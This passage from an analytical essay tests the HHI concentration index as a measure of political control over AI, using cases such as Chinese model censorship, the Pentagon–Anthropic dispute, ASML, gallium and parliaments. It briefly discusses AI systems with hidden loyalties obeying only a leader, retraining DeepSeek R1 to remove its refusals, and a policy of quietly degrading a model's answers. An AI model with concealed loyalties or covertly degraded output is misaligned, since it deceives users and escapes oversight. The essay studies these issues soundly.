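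The Chinese models also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilize people in support of the government, compared with 24 percent of requests to express support for it. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who worry more about collective action than about criticism. It is hard to see a purely commercial reason for a company to refuse to help with a pro-government rally.

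American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, though no Chinese regulator had to approve them. They refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found some censorship in every group, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. Similar refusals by several companies therefore do not prove that one authority is directing them. The case for state direction in China rests on the refusals together with a written rule and a regulator that enforces it.

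One objection is that states often fail to control firms. If the Chinese state had complete control over political content, refusal rates probably would not have ranged from 10 to 60 percent. Companies may also refuse more than the state wants, possibly because they fear punishment for refusing too little. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone, although some criticism is useful to rulers because it tells them what people are angry about. The state also loses some control once a company publishes a model for anyone to download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

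These failures mean that an HHI score of 10,000 would overstate the state's control, even on political subjects. They are less reassuring for a Chinese citizen who can use only registered services, because a model that refuses more than the state requires still doesn't help them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has no equivalent registration system. When the government wanted to change an AI company's policy in 2026, it used its position as a customer and national security law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

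US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

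In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. A single buyer thus set the same condition for all its suppliers, regardless of their market shares. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions on use.

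Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

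On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. On September 25, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by a 2–1 vote. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

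On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

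The government never got Anthropic to drop the two restrictions, so it did not control the company on that question. But it could punish Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The government could also do without Claude. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, none of which would "hold any veto power" over it.

That remark complicates the usual view that competition protects against concentrated power. The more good suppliers a government has, the less it loses when one of them refuses a demand. If Anthropic had been the only company with a frontier model, the market's HHI would have been 10,000 and the department would have had much more to lose from a break with it. The department would also have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act, so a monopoly might not have protected Anthropic's restrictions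 for long. Still, a lower HHI can shift power from each firm to the state.

Some people think the greater danger in this dispute was the company's power. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals court, argues that a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". It says elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how to fight wars, and a supplier that disagrees should decline the business. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The better argument depends on what the restrictions cover and who should be able to set them, and market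 shares are irrelevant to both questions.

### Twenty companies or two countries?

Counting countries instead of companies raises the HHI from about 490 to more than 4,000. The lower figure is Akimitsu's company-level HHI for 2025, equivalent to about twenty equal developers. Of the 164 frontier models in the data, Chinese organizations released 79 (48 percent) and American ones 68 (41 percent). Squaring and adding the unrounded shares of these two countries alone gives about 4,040 points, equivalent to about two and a half equal countries.

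The same thing happens with usage. OpenRouter's company-level HHI was about 1,150, but Chinese models had about 66 percent of its activity in July 2026 and American models had 33 percent, so the two countries contribute 5,445 points to a country-level HHI.

The country score measures where developers are based and treats all developers in a country as one actor, so it doesn't show that two actors control AI. In the United States, a company refused the president's demand, and a judge blocked part of the punishment. The government was not united either, since it was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model while defending its ban on Anthropic in court. The country score also leaves out control from abroad. The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese developers, which gives it some power over companies that count toward China's share.

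An intermediate assumption is that the Chinese state can direct all Chinese developers while American ones remain independent. China's block would then contribute about 2,320 points. The other developers together can add at most the original 490, so the score would be between 2,320 and 2,810. The same 164 models therefore produce a score far below the 1,800 threshold if no state directs its developers, and above it if only China does.

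These scores don't show who controls whom. An analyst has to decide that before choosing which companies to group together. Grouping by country may be reasonable for some subjects, such as political speech in China, where there is separate evidence of state direction. For military use of AI in the United States, the Anthropic dispute suggests that the government has considerable leverage over suppliers but can't simply treat their models as its own.

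### Minority stakes and the modified HHI

Shared ownership can also link firms that look independent. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a modified HHI (MHHI) that accounts for such links. Cournot's model assumes that a firm's managers care only about its own profit. The MHHI changes that one assumption, so that managers also give some weight to the profits of other firms in which the people who control their firm have a stake.

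Let wⱼₖ be the weight that firm j's managers give to a dollar of firm k's profit, compared with a dollar of their own firm's. When firm j produces one more unit, the price falls slightly for every firm. Managers who care about firm k count part of its loss as well as their own, so they hold back more output. Firm j's margin becomes

(P − cⱼ)/P = (sⱼ + Σ wⱼₖsₖ)/ε

where the sum runs over all the other firms. Averaging the margins by market share, as in the derivation of the ordinary HHI, gives MHHI/ε, with

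MHHI = HHI + Σ wⱼₖsⱼsₖ

where the sum now runs over every ordered pair of different firms. The weight comes from ownership and influence:

wⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ

Here βᵢₖ is the fraction of firm k's profit that investor i receives, and γᵢⱼ is investor i's influence over firm j's decisions. If no investor who influences one firm has a stake in another, all the weights are zero and the MHHI equals the ordinary HHI.

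Suppose a cloud company has 20 percent of the market for AI models, a separate AI developer has 25 percent, and eleven other firms have 5 percent each. The HHI is 400 + 625 + 275 = 1,300. The cloud company then buys a quarter of the developer, and one other investor owns the rest. The cloud company's shareholders have no other stake in the developer. The ordinary HHI stays at 1,300, but the MHHI depends on how much influence comes with the stake.

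| Arrangement | Cloud company's weight on developer's profit | Developer's weight on cloud company's profit | MHHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 25% stake with no influence | 0.25 | 0 | 1,425 |
| 25% stake with 25% of the influence | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1,625 |
| 25% stake with all of the influence | 0.25 | 4 | 3,425 |
| Full merger | 1 | 1 | 2,300 |

A quarter stake can score higher than a full merger because the cloud company keeps every dollar of its own profit but only 25 cents of each dollar the developer earns. If it controlled the developer's decisions, it would be willing to give up almost four dollars of the developer's profit to gain one dollar itself, which a full owner would not do.

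The MHHI captures links between firms better than the ordinary HHI, but it is still a formula for profit margins. If the cloud company sold no models of its own, its stake in the developer would add nothing to the MHHI, even if the developer depended on the cloud company's data centers.

The formula also requires someone to estimate each investor's influence, which may have little to do with the size of the investment. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the company and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owned about 26 percent, but the foundation had the right to appoint the board. An analyst who assumed that influence was proportional to ownership would have wrongly concluded that Microsoft had slightly more influence than the foundation over who sat on the board.

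### Who decides inside a company

A company's market share doesn't show who runs it, even when the company is independent of governments and other firms. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned only about 2 percent of the company. The structure Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, before it went public, gives him and the other founders far more power than a stake that size normally would.

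Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes two centers of control. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would reduce a 2 percent stake to 0.4 percent but leave the founders' joint vote unchanged. Their control ends if the joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

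In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg could elect Meta's whole board without anyone else's support. He owned about 13 percent of the company's shares but had about 61 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. At Anthropic the founders need the trust's cooperation to change most of the board, and no founder alone owns the 50.1 percent vote. Despite this difference, each company would add 225 points to the HHI if it had 15 percent of a market.

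Control of a company depends on more than votes, because leaders also need people to carry out their decisions. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees also sometimes side with their employer's competitors. In March 2026 a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records, although OpenAI had just made its own deal with the Pentagon.

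Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this restraint. A leader who wants to do something illegal today needs engineers, security staff and managers to help, any of whom might refuse or tell the authorities. If AI systems did the work and obeyed only the leader, few people would be able to object. The systems might even have loyalties that other employees could not detect.

Suppose a secret project needs 200 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. Real employees don't decide independently, because a leader would choose loyal people and one person's refusal might encourage others. The example still shows how a company could become much easier for one person to misuse without gaining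 any customers.

People often cite the events at OpenAI in November 2023 as a reason to doubt that formal control matters much. The board used its legal right to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Founders with a majority of the votes face similar limits, because employees can quit and investors can sell. Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds in 2022, partly because investors disliked Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. He laid off 11,000 people that year but kept investing heavily in virtual reality.

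So formal votes overstate founders' freedom at present. But the OpenAI employees had leverage because the company could not function without them. If AI systems had been able to do their jobs, the employees' threat to leave would have carried much less weight, and the board's decision might have stood. Automation would make formal control more important than it was in 2023. That could protect the public if those with formal control, such as a board or a trust, wanted to stop a dangerous leader, but if the leader also had the votes, the public would lose the protection that employees' leverage provides.

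Developers could replace some of the lost restraint by training AI systems to refuse illegal or abusive orders, including orders from the company's own leaders. This would work only if the leaders could not quietly retrain the systems. Refusals can also restrain citizens rather than the people in power, as when models in the Chinese experiments declined to help organize a lawful petition.

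## When a concentrated market is politically harmless

The argument's fourth step is that a market with an HHI above 1,800 can be politically harmless. The only gas station on a remote road is one example. But nobody feared that gas stations would control governments, so the step is interesting only if it also holds for products that governments or citizens badly need.

Four conditions would help make such a market safe:

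- Buyers can switch to a substitute at short notice.
- The law binds the dominant actor, and the people who enforce it do not depend on that actor.
- Nobody can decide alone how to use the dominant position.
- The product gives its owner no way to coerce people, either by withholding it or by using it against them.

The longer a buyer can hold out, the more time a new supplier can take to deliver. A hospital with six months of spare parts loses little if its supplier cuts it off and a new one can deliver in four. If it has parts for only one month, the old supplier can threaten it with three months of broken machines. Substitutes also protect a buyer only against a supplier that threatens to withhold its product. If a company could use its AI system to break into a ministry's computers, being able to buy AI from other companies would not protect the ministry.

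Dividing authority among three bodies makes a buyer safer if all three must agree before anyone cuts it off. But if all three must agree before anyone supplies the buyer, any one of them can cut it off.

### ASML and the governments that license its exports

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips. Its market therefore has an HHI of 10,000, the highest possible score, and a chipmaker that loses access has no other supplier. But the Dutch government, not ASML, decides which countries may have the machines. A Chinese chipmaker ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

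The US and Dutch governments are now arguing about ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict China's access to many of these machines and to servicing for those it already has. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*, 2026). The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Its trade minister told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In early December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider,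 *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

A Chinese chipmaker can buy from ASML only if ASML agrees to sell, the Dutch government grants a license and the US government does not interfere. This division of authority hurts the buyer because any of the three can block the sale.

ASML has some political power. In March 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for the region around the company's headquarters, after ASML had hinted that it might expand abroad. ASML had this influence because it could take jobs and exports elsewhere, and it would have had much of the same influence even with a strong competitor. ASML can also disable its most advanced machines remotely, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report about preparations for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That would stop a factory's existing production, whereas refusing to sell new machines only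 stops the factory from expanding. But if ASML tried to blackmail a government this way, Dutch police could arrest its managers, and the German company that makes its mirrors could stop supplying ASML.

Taken literally, the fourth step fits ASML, since the dominant firm has little political control of its own. But the market is not harmless, because a government could cut off a chipmaker. An HHI of 10,000 correctly suggests that someone has this power, but doesn't show that it is a government.

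### Gallium

The market for gallium, a metal used in some chips, has an HHI of 9,804, slightly below ASML's. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and has openly used that position. It began requiring export licenses in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply.

China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension, but only to January 27, 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate ban on exports to US military users remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Japan also went without Chinese gallium for four months before shipments resumed in 2026 (Nurmamat, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, 2026). The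 HHI was above 9,000 throughout, so it could not be used to tell whether China was selling in a given month.

What China gained is unclear. The 2025 suspension was part of a truce in which the United States also postponed some of its export restrictions, but China's rare earth controls covered far more products and probably mattered more.

A factory that needs gallium to make a chip can't make the chip without it, but an official who looked only at prices would have seen little reason to worry. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, tripling its price makes the chip only 0.2 percent more expensive.

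Gallium currently fails all four conditions. Akimitsu lists no substitute material, the Chinese state writes the law governing exports, and one ministry can impose or suspend a ban. The lack of other suppliers is easier to change than it looks, however. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminum. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, and existing alumina and zinc processing could yield five times current world production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Their buyers paid less but lost the alternative suppliers that would have protected them later.

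The score of 9,804 treats China as a single seller. If ten Chinese companies each produced a tenth of the country's gallium, the HHI calculated by company would be about 980. An antitrust agency would normally use company shares, so it might class the market as unconcentrated even though one government could close it.

Someone defending the HHI as a political warning could fairly cite ASML and gallium. In both cases a high score, computed for the right actors, correctly points to an input that a state can withhold.

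### Public broadcasting

Broadcasting may offer a better example of harmless concentration. The BBC was Britain's only television broadcaster until 1955, so the market had an HHI of 10,000, yet the country remained a democracy and governments lost elections. Two cross-country studies seem to disagree about whether Britain was typical.

Timothy Neff and Victor Pickard compared public media in 33 countries in *Funding Democracy* (2021). Countries where public broadcasters had generous, secure funding and strong legal protection for their independence tended to score higher on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. This is a correlation in a small sample. Rich, stable democracies can more easily afford a good broadcaster and may be more willing to respect its independence. The Democracy Index also takes media freedom into account, so part of the correlation comes from how the index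 is calculated.

*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh, Nenova and Shleifer, 2003) examined the ownership of the largest newspapers and television stations in 97 countries. More state ownership was associated with less press freedom, fewer political rights, and worse health and education. These worse outcomes did not seem to be limited to countries where the state had a monopoly, so a lower HHI did not rule them out. The study can't establish that state ownership caused them, because dictators tend to take over the media. Its data come from around 1999, and ownership alone doesn't show whether a broadcaster is independent of the ministers who fund it.

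The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Neff and Pickard measured funding and legal independence, while Djankov and colleagues measured ownership across a sample that included many more dictatorships. A state broadcaster with 60 percent of the audience adds 3,600 points to the HHI whether its editors answer to an independent board or to the president. Both studies fit the view that binding law and divided authority make a dominant broadcaster safe, but neither tested it directly.

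Those protections can also disappear quickly. In January 2016 a new Polish law gave the treasury minister the power to appoint the heads of public television and radio, and public television soon became a mouthpiece for the governing party. This didn't require any change in audience shares, so the HHI would have been the same the day before the law and the day after.

### One Western AI project

Some people have proposed deliberately creating an AI monopoly by merging the leading Western efforts into a single project. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Supporters hope it would face less pressure to cut corners on safety and could better protect its models from theft.

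In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think a single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies but might lead China to speed up. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would be a more attractive target. They could not tell whether a single project would be better on balance for either racing or security.

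They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and they gave three reasons. The project would have no Western rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Other people would have worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. And it would be closer to the US government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than five.

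They tentatively concluded that centralizing is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power. They stressed that this conclusion is very uncertain and listed ways they could be wrong. For instance, it might be possible to secure one project but not several, or the risk of losing control of AI might be large enough to outweigh the political risk. They put the risk of losing control below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues did.

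Their analysis also gives the fourth step some support. They think the difference between good and bad versions of a single project matters much more than whether there is one project or several. In a bad version, a small group close to the government has unchecked power. A good version might only train models and test their safety, then let many companies adapt the models and sell access, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. In both versions, the project would be the only one training advanced models in the West, so the HHI for that market would be 10,000.

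A politically harmless monopoly is hard to keep harmless. A company with competitors has to sell access to survive, but a monopoly sells access only because a policy requires it, and that policy can change. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan robust enough to stop a monopoly project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

### Intelsat's shared ownership

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested that an international AI project could learn from Intelsat, an organization that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. For years Intelsat carried nearly all international satellite calls outside the Soviet bloc, but its members owned it jointly.

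Comsat, the American member of Intelsat, began with 61 percent of the votes, enough to control every decision under simple majority rule. But the founding agreement required important decisions to have at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's votes, so Comsat could block decisions but needed partners to reach 73.5 percent. New rules in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 percent and allowed nearly all of the governors together to outvote a large member that objected. The political balance therefore changed a great deal while Intelsat's market share hardly changed.

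Intelsat met other conditions for harmless concentration. Members could send calls through undersea cables instead, and they owned their ground stations. Satellites that relay telephone calls are also of little use for overthrowing a government.

Even so, shared ownership did not stop the United States from using its control of an essential input, rocket launches, to coerce other countries. When France and West Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, it agreed only if the satellites did not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments then developed their own rocket, Ariane.

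An AI project would be a much harder case. Its systems might be able to hack, design weapons or replace officials, and its members might have no equivalent of undersea cables to fall back on. If the data centers were all in one country, that country's government could seize them regardless of the voting rules. Members could reduce this risk by keeping copies of the models and enough computers to run them, but more places would need protection from thieves.

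### Is unused power harmless?

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to calling any of these arrangements harmless just because nothing bad has happened. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time, so the slave has reason to keep him happy.

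A government's power to take over a company can influence the company even if the government never uses it, so counting only actual takeovers would miss this influence. During the General Strike of 1926, Winston Churchill wanted the government to take over the BBC, then a private company with a monopoly on radio. The cabinet left the BBC alone, but the BBC's manager, John Reith, knew that the cabinet could change its mind, and the BBC kept the leader of the Labour opposition off the air.

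Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, makes a similar objection about AI. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could quietly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, then dropped it after researchers complained. Konwinski objected most to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision, and he writes that good intentions "are not a governance system".

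A defender of the fourth step can reply that binding constraints remove the owner's capacity to abuse power. Pettit agrees that power is not domination if the people subject to it effectively control how it is used. A tax collector who can take only what a fair law allows does not dominate taxpayers. On this view, a monopoly is benign if its owner can't abuse it, but not if its owner merely chooses not to.

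The disagreement is then about what it means to say that someone "can't" abuse power. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that every constraint depends on people upholding it, and enough of them could always decide to stop, so if the mere possibility of abuse is domination, everyone is always dominated. Other critics think freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a very small risk takes away very little freedom.

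Given Simpson's objection, it is unreasonable to demand that abuse be impossible, but some constraints are stronger than others. A constraint is stronger if more independent people would have to cooperate to remove it, and if others could respond in time. In Poland, a single law changed who ran public television, but voters could still replace the government, and did so in 2023. If the owner of a far more capable AI system broke the rules, others might be unable to put things right later. The constraints on an AI monopoly would therefore need to be much stronger than those on a broadcaster, and in place before the monopoly gained its lead.

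### The lawsuit over slowing AI

Competitors sometimes coordinate to limit their own AI work, and antitrust law can treat this as a harm. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He wanted to give safety work time to catch up without halting training. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

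Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. They argued that their subscriptions are worth less because the companies agreed to improve products more slowly than competition would require, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The complaint cites no leaked documents and does not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). It relies almost entirely on public statements, including OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

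The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" but not to a company slowing down by itself, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their lawyer also thinks that leaving AI safety to private agreements among powerful companies could be catastrophic, so their side is concerned about safety as well as prices.

The plaintiffs have a serious legal argument, because courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that safety may not be a defense even if a court does consider the reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that such bidding led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this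 defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead adds that the firm commitments, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also help prove that there was an illegal agreement.

The companies have plausible answers. Praising a competitor's essay is not agreeing to a particular speed, and the law generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation. Amodei also wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

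The HHI would not register such an agreement, because no company's market share would change. If the four companies had 30, 25, 20 and 10 percent of the market, counting them as one actor on the pace of AI development would raise the score from about 2,025 to about 7,225, which would make the agreement look like a dangerous concentration of power.

But it could also prevent one company from gaining a decisive lead. In the earlier example, automated research ran at nine times the ordinary speed, and a four-month lead grew to 36 months of progress. If both companies kept to three times the ordinary speed, the lead would peak at 12 months. Buyers would wait longer for better models, which is the harm the plaintiffs describe, but governments and rivals would have a better chance of stopping the leader.

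That benefit depends on whether the companies keep their promises and on who is left out, since companies outside the agreement could catch up or overtake them. The four could also use a safety standard to keep out new competitors, and Trump administration officials have called their request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and private evaluators cannot.

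Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed agency guidance. One warned that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

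Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability. Companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The statute would also partly answer Pettit, because an elected legislature would set the limits and the companies could not drop them whenever they liked.

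## What happened when concentration formulas were applied to political power

The HHI has been a misleading measure of political control in several of the cases so far. The problem could be the 1,800 threshold or the formula itself. Officials can correct the mistakes by moving the threshold if the formula ranks cases in the right order. But if a safer case scores higher than a more dangerous one, no threshold can classify both correctly.

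Some evidence comes from political scientists and media regulators, who have used the sum of squared shares, or a similar formula, for about half a century to study parliaments, great powers and the news media.

### Parliaments

In 1979 the political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced the effective number of parties, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI of the parties' seat shares. The effective number of firms is calculated the same way. Because the measure weights parties by size, it does not count a party with one seat the same as a party with two hundred, and it does not need an arbitrary cutoff to exclude small parties. *The effective number of relevant parties* (Caulier and Dumont, 2005) describes it as the standard measure for comparing party systems.

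Suppose the parties in one parliament have 51, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 9 of its 100 seats, and the parties in another have 34, 33 and 33. The largest party in the first parliament can pass any ordinary law by itself, while no party in the second can pass anything without help. But the first parliament has an HHI of 3,082, or 3.24 effective parties, and the second has an HHI of 3,334, or 3.00 effective parties, so by this measure the parliament with a majority party is more fragmented.

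Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the first parliament also flags the second, and a threshold of 3,200 would flag only the second. The fault is in the formula, since splitting the opposition into small parties lowers the score without weakening the majority party.

Taagepera himself suggested a repair in 1999, which was to report a second number, the reciprocal of the largest party's share. This number is below 2 whenever one party has a majority. In *Conservation of Balance in the Size of Parties*, Taagepera compares the pair to a mean and a standard deviation, and proposes an index of balance:

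b = −log(largest party's share) / log(number of parties with seats)

The measure runs from 0, when one party has almost everything, to 1, when all parties are equal. In *Constructing the number of parties*, Dunleavy and Boucek (2003) preferred a single figure, the average of the effective number of parties and the reciprocal of the largest party's share.

| Measure | Seats of 51, 10, 10, 10, 10, 9 | Seats of 34, 33, 33 |
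|---|---|---|
| HHI | 3,082 | 3,334 |
| Effective number of parties | 3.24 | 3.00 |
| Reciprocal of the largest share | 1.96 | 2.94 |
| Average of the two previous rows | 2.60 | 2.97 |
| Index of balance | 0.38 | 0.98 |

All three repairs rank the two parliaments correctly because they give extra weight to the largest party's share. But Dunleavy and Boucek write that no perfect measure exists, and that a change in the effective number can reflect a mathematical quirk rather than a change in party competition.

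Caulier and Dumont object that a score such as 2.60 is still misleading when only one party matters. They discuss ten imaginary parliaments from Taagepera that all have about 3.00 effective parties. In one, three equal parties share the seats, while in another, one party has 57 percent of the seats and faces 22 tiny opponents. Taagepera had asked of a party with a majority, "how much does it matter whether it has 53 or 57%?" Caulier and Dumont think it doesn't matter for passing laws, so the score should be exactly 1 in both cases.

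Even the effective number and the largest share together can miss important differences. In two of the ten parliaments, the largest party has 48 percent of the seats. In one, the other parties have 23, 21 and 8 percent, so they can form a majority without the largest party. In the other, the second party has 32 percent and twenty parties have 1 percent each. The largest party needs only three of these small parties to form a majority, while the second party needs nineteen to form one without the largest.

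Caulier and Dumont therefore replace each party's seat share with its voting power, using the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a party's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If three parties have 45, 45 and 10 percent of the seats, any two of them make a majority, so all three have equal power. A party with a majority has all the power, so the effective number of parties is 1.

To calculate voting power, an analyst has to know the rule for making decisions. If amending the constitution takes 67 of 100 votes, the party with 51 seats needs two partners. The analyst can't tell from seat shares alone whether the rule is 51 votes or 67. An AI market has no written decision rule, and a company doesn't gain the power to govern when it reaches 51 percent of sales. The nearest equivalent to a majority is a decisive lead, and nobody knows in advance how large that lead has to be.

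The HHI works better when used only to rule out a majority. When one party holds 51 percent of the seats, the effective number of parties can be anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.8, depending on how its opponents divide the rest. Hanretty, in *The effective number of parties given the share of the largest component*, traces such bounds to Taagepera. As with firms, an HHI of 1,800 or less rules out a majority. But a party can come close to a majority while the HHI is below 1,800, for example with 40 seats against sixty parties that have one seat each. It would need the votes of eleven small parties to pass a law, while its opponents would need 51 of the sixty to pass one without it.

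### Great powers and war

In a 1972 study, J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey used a close relative of the HHI to test two old theories about war among the great powers. One is that peace is more likely when the great powers are about equally strong, since none can expect an easy victory. The other is that peace is more likely when one power or a few are so strong that nobody dares to challenge them.

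For each great power they measured six things: total population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, the size of the armed forces and military spending. They averaged the country's shares of the six totals to get its share of great-power capabilities, then measured how unequal these shares were. Taagepera and Ray (1977), in *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, give the formula for this index, known as CON:

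CON = √[(H − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

N is the number of great powers, and H is the HHI with shares written as fractions. H can't fall below 1/N, its value when all powers are equal, so CON subtracts that minimum and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Five equal powers have an HHI of 2,000 and two equal powers have 5,000, but CON is 0 in both cases.

CON isolates inequality, whereas the HHI mixes inequality with the number of actors. If V is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their average, then

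H = 1/N + V²/N

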